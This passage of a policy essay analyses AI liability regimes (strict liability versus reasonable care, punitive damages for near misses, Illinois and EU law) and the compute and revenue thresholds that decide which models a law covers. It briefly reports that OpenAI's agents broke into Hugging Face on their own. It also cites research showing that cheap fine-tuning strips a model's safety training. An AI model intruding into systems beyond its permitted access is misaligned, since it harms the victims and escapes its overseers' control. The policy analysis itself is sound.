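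The standards differ over who bears the harm that remains after a company has been careful. Under reasonable care the victims bear it, so the company ignores it when deciding how much of a risky activity to do. A driver who is as careful as his neighbour but drives twice as far will cause about twice as many accidents, yet a court will consider only how carefully he drove. An AI developer similarly chooses how many models to release, how capable to make them, and whether to release a particular model.

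An invented example shows how much liability for misuse can matter. A company will earn $80 million if it releases a model. Without special precautions, there is a 1 in 500 chance that criminals will use the model to cause $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $200 million. Precautions costing $10 million would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000 and the expected harm to $100 million.

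Under a reasonable care standard, a court would expect the company to spend $10 million to avoid $100 million of expected harm. The company therefore takes the precautions, releases the model and keeps $70 million. If the catastrophe happens, the victims have no claim. Society gains $80 million and spends $10 million, but the expected harm is $100 million, so the release leaves society $30 million worse off on average.

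Under strict liability, the company bears the remaining $100 million of expected harm. It expects to lose $30 million if it releases the model with the precautions and $120 million if it releases the model without them, so it does better by not releasing.

A court could in principle reach the same result under reasonable care by holding that the release itself was careless. Courts seldom do this, because they would have to evaluate the whole activity as well as one missing precaution. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to weigh the model's total benefits against its risks, and this model would fail because its $100 million of risk exceeds its $80 million of benefits.

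The example also favours strict liability by counting only the company's earnings as a benefit. Suppose that customers and researchers gain another $50 million that the company cannot charge for. Society would then gain $20 million on average from the release, but under strict liability the company would still refuse, because it would pay for all the harm and collect only part of the benefit. The larger the benefits that companies cannot charge for, the more strict liability will discourage worthwhile releases.

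### When the company cannot pay

A company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell examined the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), named after the legal term for a defendant too poor to be worth suing. If the company in the example has only $20 billion, it expects to pay $20 million in damages with precautions and $40 million without them. It still takes the precautions, because they save more than their $10 million cost, but it now releases the model and expects to keep $50 million. If it has only $4 billion, the precautions would save it $4 million and cost $10 million, so it releases the model without them.

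| What the company can pay | Standard | What it does | Its expected profit | Society's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Reasonable care | Takes precautions and releases | $70 million | −$30 million |
| $100 billion | Strict liability | Does not release | $0 | $0 |
| $20 billion | Strict liability | Takes precautions and releases | $50 million | −$30 million |
| $7 billion | Reasonable care | Takes precautions and releases | $70 million | −$30 million |
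| $7 billion | Strict liability | Skips precautions and releases | $66 million | −$120 million |
| $4 billion | Either | Skips precautions and releases | $72 million | −$120 million |

In this example, strict liability stops the release only if the company can pay at least $70 billion. It also produces less care than negligence when the company has between $5 billion and $10 billion. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability the same precautions only halve its chance of having to pay. This advantage of negligence assumes that courts can tell whether the company was careful, which is doubtful for AI.

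Anthropic had enough cash in mid-2026 to cover the harm in the example. Most developers have far less, and even a rich one could put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell's remedies include requiring a company to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance before it begins a dangerous activity. This requirement works somewhat like a licence, because a company with neither the assets nor an insurer cannot proceed.

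### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for strict liability for the harms of advanced AI, together with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also allow them when an accident small enough to compensate shows that the developer risked one too large to compensate. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, while the company still exists and the courts still function.

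In the example, the company with $20 billion could not pay for $80 billion of the possible harm, which has an expected value of $80 million with precautions in place. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes, with a chance of 1 in 100 with precautions and 1 in 50 without. If a court charged $8 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the company would pay the missing $80 million on average. It would again expect to lose $30 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it.

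The method works less well for the company with $4 billion, which cannot pay $8 billion. But the company would at least take the precautions, because it could lose everything in a near miss.

The break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face is a plausible candidate for such a charge, and Hugging Face could sue for its costs. Under Weil's rule, a court would also have to estimate how likely a similar failure was to end in disaster. Nobody knows how to calculate that precisely, and two expert witnesses' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

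American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's actual loss would be lawful. An $8 billion award for a near miss that did $100 million of damage would be 80 times the loss. But the Court has let judges consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which gives Weil's side an argument. A legislature that adopted his scheme should still expect a challenge.

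Making companies pay heavily for near misses also gives them a reason to hide those incidents, and everyone else would then miss the warning. Penalties for concealment would help only if somebody discovers it.

### Suing the criminal instead

Opponents of developer liability often reply that the criminal should pay, since he chose to do the harm. Criminal law already punishes him, but victims could recover almost nothing from him, because someone who starts an epidemic will not have $100 billion and may be dead or unidentified. The threat of damages is also unlikely to deter anyone prepared to commit mass murder. The developer can pay something and can make the crime harder. Suing the developer does not let the criminal off, because a court can hold both responsible and let the developer recover what it can from him.

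In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic argued that AI developers should share responsibility for misuse, although makers of most other goods do not. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, it wrote, courts would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, who "realistically has no ability to prevent this misuse". AI systems are different because developers can train them to avoid destructive behaviour. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models by others and to take reasonable measures against them.

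Anthropic gave up the fertiliser makers' best defence when it accepted that duty. The argument for the duty fits models on a developer's own servers particularly well, since the developer can see requests, refuse them and close accounts. But the ability to prevent misuse does not by itself make a developer liable. The Port Authority argued that the fertiliser makers could also have made misuse harder, and it lost. Anthropic described the bill as "strengthening and clarifying" existing law. The strengthening was necessary because a court might otherwise have treated a model more like fertiliser than like an unlocked door.

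The laptop analogy supports reasonable care better than strict liability. Reasonable care makes developers liable for misuse they could reasonably have prevented, whereas strict liability also makes them pay for misuse that got past every reasonable safeguard. Defenders of strict liability can answer that a developer can always prevent misuse by not releasing the model. The same is true of every product, and people do not usually expect a knife maker to stop making knives, but the answer becomes more convincing as the possible harm grows.

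### Weights that nobody can recall

Under strict liability, a developer that publishes a model's weights might have to pay years later for harm done with a copy that a stranger altered. Altering a copy can be cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

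Supporters of strict liability can reply that a developer knows all this before it publishes. If a release is irreversible and its safeguards are easy to remove, the developer ought to weigh that first, and strict liability gives it a reason to do so. Anthropic's 2024 proposal took a similar approach. Someone who modified a model would have become responsible for it as a new model only after spending at least $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater. The developer would therefore have stayed responsible for a model that someone had altered for $200.

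The reply does not solve the problem of unpaid benefits. A company that gives its weights away earns little from the researchers and small businesses that use them, yet under strict liability it would also pay for the harm criminals do with them. Strict liability could therefore stop the release of a modest model that is good for the public. For a model that can help make a biological weapon, the expected harm is likely to exceed even generous estimates of those benefits. A legislature could reasonably limit strict liability to catastrophic harms and keep the usual rules for developers of ordinary open models.

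### Risks that insurers cannot price

Insurers set premiums largely from past claims, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. A single catastrophe could also lead thousands of policyholders to claim at once. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the losses to get them to resume. Strict liability might similarly require AI developers to buy insurance that no insurer offers.

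Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Politico, in remarks relayed by PPC Land, that compulsory insurance "would be a decent step". He thinks it would force insurers to work out what the risks are. An insurer would probably want to inspect a developer's security and charge more if it was poor. Strict liability may make premiums easier to set, since the insurer has to estimate the chance of harm but not the chance that a jury will find the developer careless.

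Nuclear power offers a partial model for AI liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners contribute to a shared pool that pays once an operator's own insurance runs out. The insurance system paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Act also caps industry payments for one accident at roughly $16 billion, so the public carries the risk of larger losses. In comments to Politico, Weil warned against copying only the cap for AI. Nuclear plants operate under detailed safety rules based on a settled understanding of what prevents accidents, and AI has no equivalent. If the government covered AI's worst risks without such rules, developers would have less reason to reduce those risks.

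An insurance requirement with a realistic limit, say $20 billion, would make the smaller companies in the example take precautions if insurers charged less to those that did, but the companies still would not take the full $100 billion into account.

### Safety plans as evidence of care

Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, the quality of a company's safety framework would count as evidence of whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic said explicitly that the developer could share liability "even if the catastrophe was partly precipitated by a downstream actor".

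This gives a company a reason to write a good plan, but the victims still have to show that the defect led to their harm. If the framework omitted biological weapons, that might be easy. If the company tested poorly for that risk, the victims would have to prove that a better test would have led the company to act differently and that the attacker would then have failed.

Under a standard of reasonable care, a judge or jury with less expertise than a specialist agency decides which precautions were good enough. Strict liability avoids that question, and it fits Anthropic's general argument for judging developers by results better than Anthropic's own proposal did. Anthropic did not draw this conclusion, though its August letter to Newsom listed insurance regulation and stronger liability for catastrophes among the ways to give companies firmer incentives.

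There is a separate dispute over whether obeying a safety law should protect a company from lawsuits. Companies use "safe harbour" for two kinds of protection. A compliance safe harbour lets a company that meets one government's rules count as meeting another's, which saves duplicate paperwork. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), was about this kind. The other kind is a liability shield, under which injured people lose their claims against the company.

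In June 2026 Anthropic opposed liability shields. Its framework recommends that compliance with a federal regime not "confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law, and that Congress not interfere with people's ordinary claims in state courts. This is close to the usual American rule that obeying a safety regulation is evidence of care but does not prove it.

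Companies have a fair argument for more protection than this, because a developer that has done everything the government required may still face a jury that judges its decisions knowing what harm followed. American law sometimes accepts the argument. Federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits over its design, while approval of a drug's label usually does not stop a patient from arguing that the warning was inadequate. The protection for devices depends on a thorough federal review of each one, and no American law yet provides for a comparable review of AI models.

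### The Illinois liability shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have protected developers without any such review. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 4 February 2026. If a developer had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model, it would have been liable for a "critical harm" only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

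A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Three features of these terms stand out:

- The shield covered only the largest harms. A developer could have been liable for carelessly helping a poisoner who injured 90 people, but not one who injured 900.
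- It did not cover every kind of misuse. If a gang directed a model through a series of thefts, the human direction would probably have kept the case outside the definition, and ordinary law would have applied.
- Nobody would have judged the protocol. It had to describe the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, but the bill set no minimum quality for them. A developer did not need a new protocol or report at all if it foresaw no material difference in risk from a model that it had already evaluated.

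SB 3444 and Anthropic's 2024 proposal both had the company write its own safety plan. A poor plan made the company easier to sue under Anthropic's proposal, but under SB 3444 it could protect the company as well as a good one. In the worked example, a shielded company would have saved the $10 million and released the model, unless a court was likely to call that reckless.

A legislator might accept a liability shield in exchange for getting companies to publish anything. In 2005, Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, partly because it feared that such suits would bankrupt a lawful industry. But that law has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on selling firearms. AI developers were also not close to bankruptcy from lawsuits in 2026, and California and New York had already required safety frameworks without offering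 immunity in return.

OpenAI backed the bill in April. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified in favour, and a spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while letting people use the technology, according to PPC Land. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). That was an exaggeration, because the bill did not protect companies from liability for intentional or reckless conduct, or for smaller harms. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the exception for intentional or reckless conduct set the bar "very low", because intent would be very hard to prove. She also said that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it carries on a highly dangerous activity.

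Cunningham told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the safe harbour, according to Transformer. She said the company had testified for the bill because it would help align state and national standards, and that some people had mistaken its being "silent" on the safe harbour for approval.

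That explanation is hard to accept in full. The shield was the bill's main provision, since developers had a duty to publish only as a condition of receiving it. Cunningham had also described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. OpenAI's change of position was still substantial, because it also endorsed SB 315, a stronger bill that Anthropic supported.

The committee deadline for SB 3444 moved three times. The Senate then returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page, which records no vote. On 6 July, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

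### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability law. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. By June only Hungary had done so, although ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

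DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was at fault, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts may presume some of these facts unless the company disproves them. The directive also removes the old limits on how much a manufacturer might owe, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

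Lawyers call this strict liability, but it is weaker than the strict liability in the worked example because the claimant has to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a court decided that a model with $10 million of precautions met that standard, the developer would pay nothing for the remaining harm and would release the model, much as it would under reasonable care. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. A developer might well use this defence if a model turned out to have an ability that no test had revealed.

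European law is clearer than American law about how a third party's crime affects the manufacturer's liability. Once a claimant has proved a defect, the manufacturer owes full compensation even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The case would therefore depend on whether weak safeguards are a defect, meaning that they leave the model less safe than the public is entitled to expect. They probably are if a user can get help with a pathogen by rewording the question three times, but probably not if getting that help takes a team of specialists months of work.

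Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. This is fair to a developer of open weights, but the new manufacturer may be a hobbyist who stripped out the safeguards and could not pay for a catastrophe. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* explains that a maker remains responsible for defects that arise later while the software is still under its control, for example because it failed to issue a security patch. Developers that keep their models on their own servers therefore have heavier continuing obligations than those that release the weights. It may make more sense to put the heavier obligations on developers that release the weights, since nobody can repair the published copies.

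The directive's effect on catastrophic risk is also limited because it covers only certain kinds of damage. It protects individual people, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). They can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some lost property and data, but not for financial loss alone, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Survivors of an AI-assisted epidemic could therefore sue, but businesses shut for a month by a cyberattack generally could not use the directive to recover their losses.

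In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act lets officials fine companies but gives injured people no right to compensation, so it does not replace liability.

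Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison suits an AI system that fails on its own, but it helps little with misuse, because no criminal causes the charger to explode.

Altman's latest idea has the same limit. Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. To his credit, the proposal covers the kind of accident his company had just had. But the developer is the obvious defendant when a model attacks someone without instructions. It is harder to decide how much the developer should pay when a customer gave the instructions.

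## Thresholds that decide which models are covered

Ordinary liability law applies to every developer, but a law that requires safety plans, audits or reports has to specify which developers it covers so that they know to comply. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which the law applies. Many have added a financial test, and the companies disagree about both.

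### Why the test has to be cheap and early

To decide which models a law covers, legislators start with something that tends to go with danger but is easier to measure. Nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous before training it, and finding out afterwards takes weeks of expert work, which is much of what these laws are meant to require. If a law covered only models known to be dangerous, a developer that never checked its model's biological skills could truthfully say it had no reason to think the law applied.

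SB 53 gives a useful list of what makes such a test good. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation. Five tests are in use or under discussion:

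- Compute: officials count the operations used in training. A developer knows this figure roughly in advance because it has to reserve the chips, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run.
- Cost: officials convert the operations into money. SB 1047 used average market prices for cloud computing, so a company could not escape by owning cheap chips.
- Revenue: officials look at the company's accounts. The answer is easy to check but reveals nothing about the model.
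- Capability: testers measure what the model can do. This comes closest to the danger, but the answer arrives only after training.
- Company: the law covers a developer because of its size or its total spending on AI, and the duties then apply to everything it does with AI.

### The figures in the laws

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Test of money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024, vetoed) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Training must also cost over $100 million |
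| EU AI Act | Over 10<sup>25</sup> creates a presumption | None |
| SB 53 (2025) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| RAISE Act as signed (December 2025) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $100 million in total compute spending; distilled models count from $5 million |
| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
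| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Heavier duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and again above $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Over 10<sup>25</sup> | Company must also have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

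California, New York and Illinois now set almost identical thresholds. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 counted a developer's total spending on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the same two numbers. That act and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027.

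The EU allows exceptions to its threshold. A developer whose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line after considering factors such as its test results and number of users. The American state laws have no equivalent, so they cover a model above the line even if it is harmless and exclude one below it even if it is dangerous.

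Whether a company must meet every threshold or only one matters as much as the numbers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling anything. If a company like that trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it would avoid the heavier duties under all three state laws because it has no revenue. It would also avoid them under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both revenue and spending above set levels. Anthropic's proposal would cover the company if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, because meeting either the revenue or the spending test is enough.

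The state laws also use revenue from the preceding calendar year. A start-up whose revenue first passed the threshold in February would have only the lighter duties until the following January, even if its newest model was the most capable in the world.

### How efficiency moves a capability below the line

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If training a model to reach a given capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, it will take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ *g*<sup>t</sup> FLOP after *t* years.

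The best-known estimate of *g* comes from Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of predicting text, and found that the computing needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. Their 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, or yearly gains of about 5.3 to 1.8 times. Amodei guessed about fourfold in January 2025. A sixfold gain is just above the interval, so it is best treated as a fast case.

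| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3 years |

At the central rate, a capability that only a covered company can build today will take about a ninth as much computing to build in two years. Anthropic's lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> delays the problem by about two years at that rate, and by only 15 months in the fast case.

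These figures are rough. Predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article is a different skill from helping with a pathogen, and the data end before developers began training models to reason at length. Two released models give a more concrete example. Epoch AI, which tracks training runs, estimates that Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which matched or beat Llama on many tests. Epoch estimates that training V3 took about a tenth as much computing. The EU's presumption applies to the Llama model but not to V3.

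Another weakness of a cost test is that computing gets cheaper. If its price fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $49 million in two years, and SB 1047 would no longer have covered it, even with the same number of operations. The bill would also have raised the $100 million threshold with inflation. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), but only the Legislature could have lowered the cost threshold.

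### More models above the line, too

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Developers keep spending more on training, so more models cross it every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects in its median forecast that 165 models will have passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10<sup>26</sup>. Regulators might not have enough staff to supervise them all. One alternative is a moving threshold, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Under the same forecast, that threshold would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

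Whether a threshold should rise as the leading models improve depends on the law's purpose. A rising threshold suits a law meant to monitor the most advanced models, whose capabilities nobody yet knows. But a model that can help a novice obtain a pathogen stays just as dangerous after a rival builds a better one. A law meant to cover such models needs a threshold that falls as efficiency gains reduce the computing needed to build them. SB 53 is mainly the first kind of law, since its yearly review is meant to keep the definition on models "at the frontier". The Legislature also noted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may become seriously dangerous and require another law. Anthropic expects the computing needed for a dangerous model to fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

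Better defences could justify the leading-edge view. If hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers spend the two years after a capability first appears building defences against it, the cheaper copies will do less harm. This is plausible for software flaws, which companies can patch in weeks, but less so for biological weapons, because vaccines and stockpiles take years.

### Computing spent when a model runs

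A compute threshold counts only the computing used in training, but users can also get better results by using more computing when they run the model. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a piece of software in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can run 100 of them and check each one automatically has an 87% chance of getting at least one that works, with no change in the model's training compute.

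The method works best where success is easy to recognise, as in hacking. An attacker growing a pathogen would need months in a laboratory to find out whether an answer was right, so 100 different answers would help much less.

Legislators could also count the cost of running a model toward the threshold, but a developer cannot know in advance how much its customers will spend. It would be more practical to require covered developers to test their models with ample computing power at run time, though this would not address models that the threshold leaves out.

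### Distillation and fine-tuning

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model learns much of what the larger one knows with far less computing, so it can come close to a frontier model in ability while staying below the threshold. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

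Drafters have dealt with these problems unevenly. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Almost all fine-tuning would have fallen below that computing threshold, which was 30% of the one for an original model, so the original developer would have kept its duties. In SB 53, all the fine-tuning that a developer applies to its own model counts toward the 10<sup>26</sup> total, which prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. But a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model with little computing power does not become a frontier developer, because the definition counts only the computing that the start-up itself used.

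New York's RAISE Act initially went furthest in covering distilled models. The original text covered any model distilled from a frontier model, and the signed version added a $5 million minimum. The amended text published by the New York State Senate has no distillation clause. A company could therefore spend $50 million distilling a frontier model and have no duties under the Act, as long as its own training stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

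Anthropic's framework treats distillation, in which rivals copy a model by asking it large numbers of questions, as theft. It calls for developers to watch for these attempts and report them to the government. This would help Anthropic commercially, since the copies compete with its products, and it would also help safety, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But the reports would not give the government any authority over the copies.

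### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computing power and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She thought governments that use thresholds anyway should let them change over time and combine them with other measures of risk.

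Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the standard defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute cannot show whether a model is dangerous, but would use it to pick out the models worth examining, because capability tends to rise with compute and officials can measure compute early and cheaply. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and likewise recommends it only as a filter. Capability tests and risk estimates would then determine how strictly the government treats the models the filter catches.

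The two sides agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Heim and Koessler do not think compute should decide whether a developer may release a model, and Hooker's evidence is strongest against laws that use it that way. If compute is used as a filter that triggers light duties, catching a harmless model is a tolerable mistake, because its developer only has to write a few unnecessary reports.

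The filter defence is much weaker for dangerous models below the compute threshold. Further testing can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but nobody will test a dangerous one below it. V3 shows that a developer can build a strong model well below even the lower threshold, and efficiency gains will produce more such models. Heim and Koessler's defence holds as long as the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. That assumption was reasonable in 2024 and probably still holds for an ability nobody has seen before, but it does not hold for the second or third company to develop that ability.

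### Covering the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should instead identify large developers, for instance by how much they spend on AI research, and regulate how those companies manage risk. The paper came out a year before Ball's planned move to OpenAI.

There are three arguments for using a company's spending, rather than the features of each model, to decide what a law covers. First, many of the worst dangers come from a company's conduct, such as poor security, careless internal use or weak supervision of AI that does research, rather than from any one model. Second, developers update their models constantly, so a law that applies model by model produces repeated disputes about when an update becomes a new model. Third, a company's spending changes more slowly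 than the technology does. A developer that finds a way to train with a tenth of the computing power will probably spend the savings on a better model, so a spending test would still cover it.

Congress treats banks in a similar way, and reserves the strictest supervision for the largest.

A spending test can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that frontier research is expensive, which works for new capabilities but not for copies of existing ones. A compute threshold fails in the same way. A spending test also needs a definition of AI research, since a carmaker may spend billions on self-driving software that could not help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic's proposal avoids covering such a carmaker by also requiring a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so it combines a company test with a low compute threshold.

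### Who gains from each line

OpenAI asked Congress for "capability-based" rules on 9 September 2026, in a post by Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane wanted the rules to cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", which is a test of size, and to leave start-ups and most open models alone. A syndicated report, NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, described the rules as tied to what models can do "rather than to company size", a contrast Lehane did not draw.

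A capability test would suit OpenAI better than a company test in one respect. OpenAI sells many models, some of them small, and has published the weights of a few. Under a capability test, only its strongest models would face the strictest duties, whereas a company test would apply those duties to everything it builds. A capability test would also favour a developer a few months behind, because its models would escape the strictest duties until it caught up.

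Anthropic's lower compute threshold would also disadvantage large developers that publish the weights of mid-sized models, because they would take on duties that the state laws do not impose. The Llama model, for example, would have fallen below every American threshold in the table but above Anthropic's 10<sup>25</sup>, and Meta is rich enough to meet the spending test. Anthropic would lose little, since it does not publish its models' weights. Anthropic's revenue and spending minimums protect smaller open-weight developers and universities, but the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> presumption has no such minimum.

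A revenue floor helps start-ups. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from that bill's supporters, likewise used the bill's $100 million cost floor to reassure start-ups that they would have little or nothing new to do. Critics close to the White House nevertheless repeated Sacks's charge of regulatory capture in September 2026. That charge is hard to sustain against a rule that applies only above $500 million in revenue. It has a little more force against the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier and the basic duties in the state laws, which cover anyone who trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but those duties are mostly paperwork.

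State laws count gross revenue from any source, so Google and Meta would cross the $500 million threshold on advertising alone. Anthropic's revenue test counts only revenue from AI, and an advertising company could argue for years about how much of its income comes from AI. The spending test covers such a company however that dispute is resolved, provided the company reports its research spending honestly.

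### Objections that hold whoever makes them

Stanciuc observed in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Its arguments therefore need careful checking, but a self-interested argument can still be right. The objection that efficiency gains weaken compute thresholds easily passes this check. Hooker raised it against such thresholds, and Anthropic concedes it while proposing one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports governing AI through computing power, also predicts that hardware and software progress will gradually weaken such rules. The calculation behind the objection is the same whether a company gains or loses from a fixed threshold.

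The objections about running costs and distillation hold for the same reason. So does the main objection to capability tests, that nobody can run them before the model exists. SB 1047 had this problem in March 2024, when it also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a 10<sup>26</sup> model on common benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A small developer would have had to forecast its own test scores to learn whether the law applied. The final text dropped the benchmark clause. Lehane's post does not resolve the problem, because it does not specify who would measure capability or when.

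Whether regulation would crush start-ups depends on the details of the rule. A strict rule that covers companies of every size would, but a light rule that begins at $500 million in revenue would not. Size has nothing to do with danger when a model copies existing capabilities, but it usually matters for new capabilities, which still tend to appear first at companies that can pay for enormous training runs.

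A legislature could meet most of the lasting objections by combining the tests. It could cover any company that spends heavily on AI, whether or not it earns revenue, and any model above a fairly low compute line, and then make the strictest duties depend on test results. It would also need a way to cover dangerous models that both criteria miss. The EU lets officials designate such models, but American companies have reason to fear that power after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June. A narrower version would let officials designate a model only after a published test showed that it had one of a list of dangerous abilities, and would at first require the developer only to test the model further and report the results. The law would then cover a cheap copy of a frontier model soon after someone noticed what it could do, though that would already be too late for a model with published weights.

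## Transparency and incident reporting as the preferred alternative

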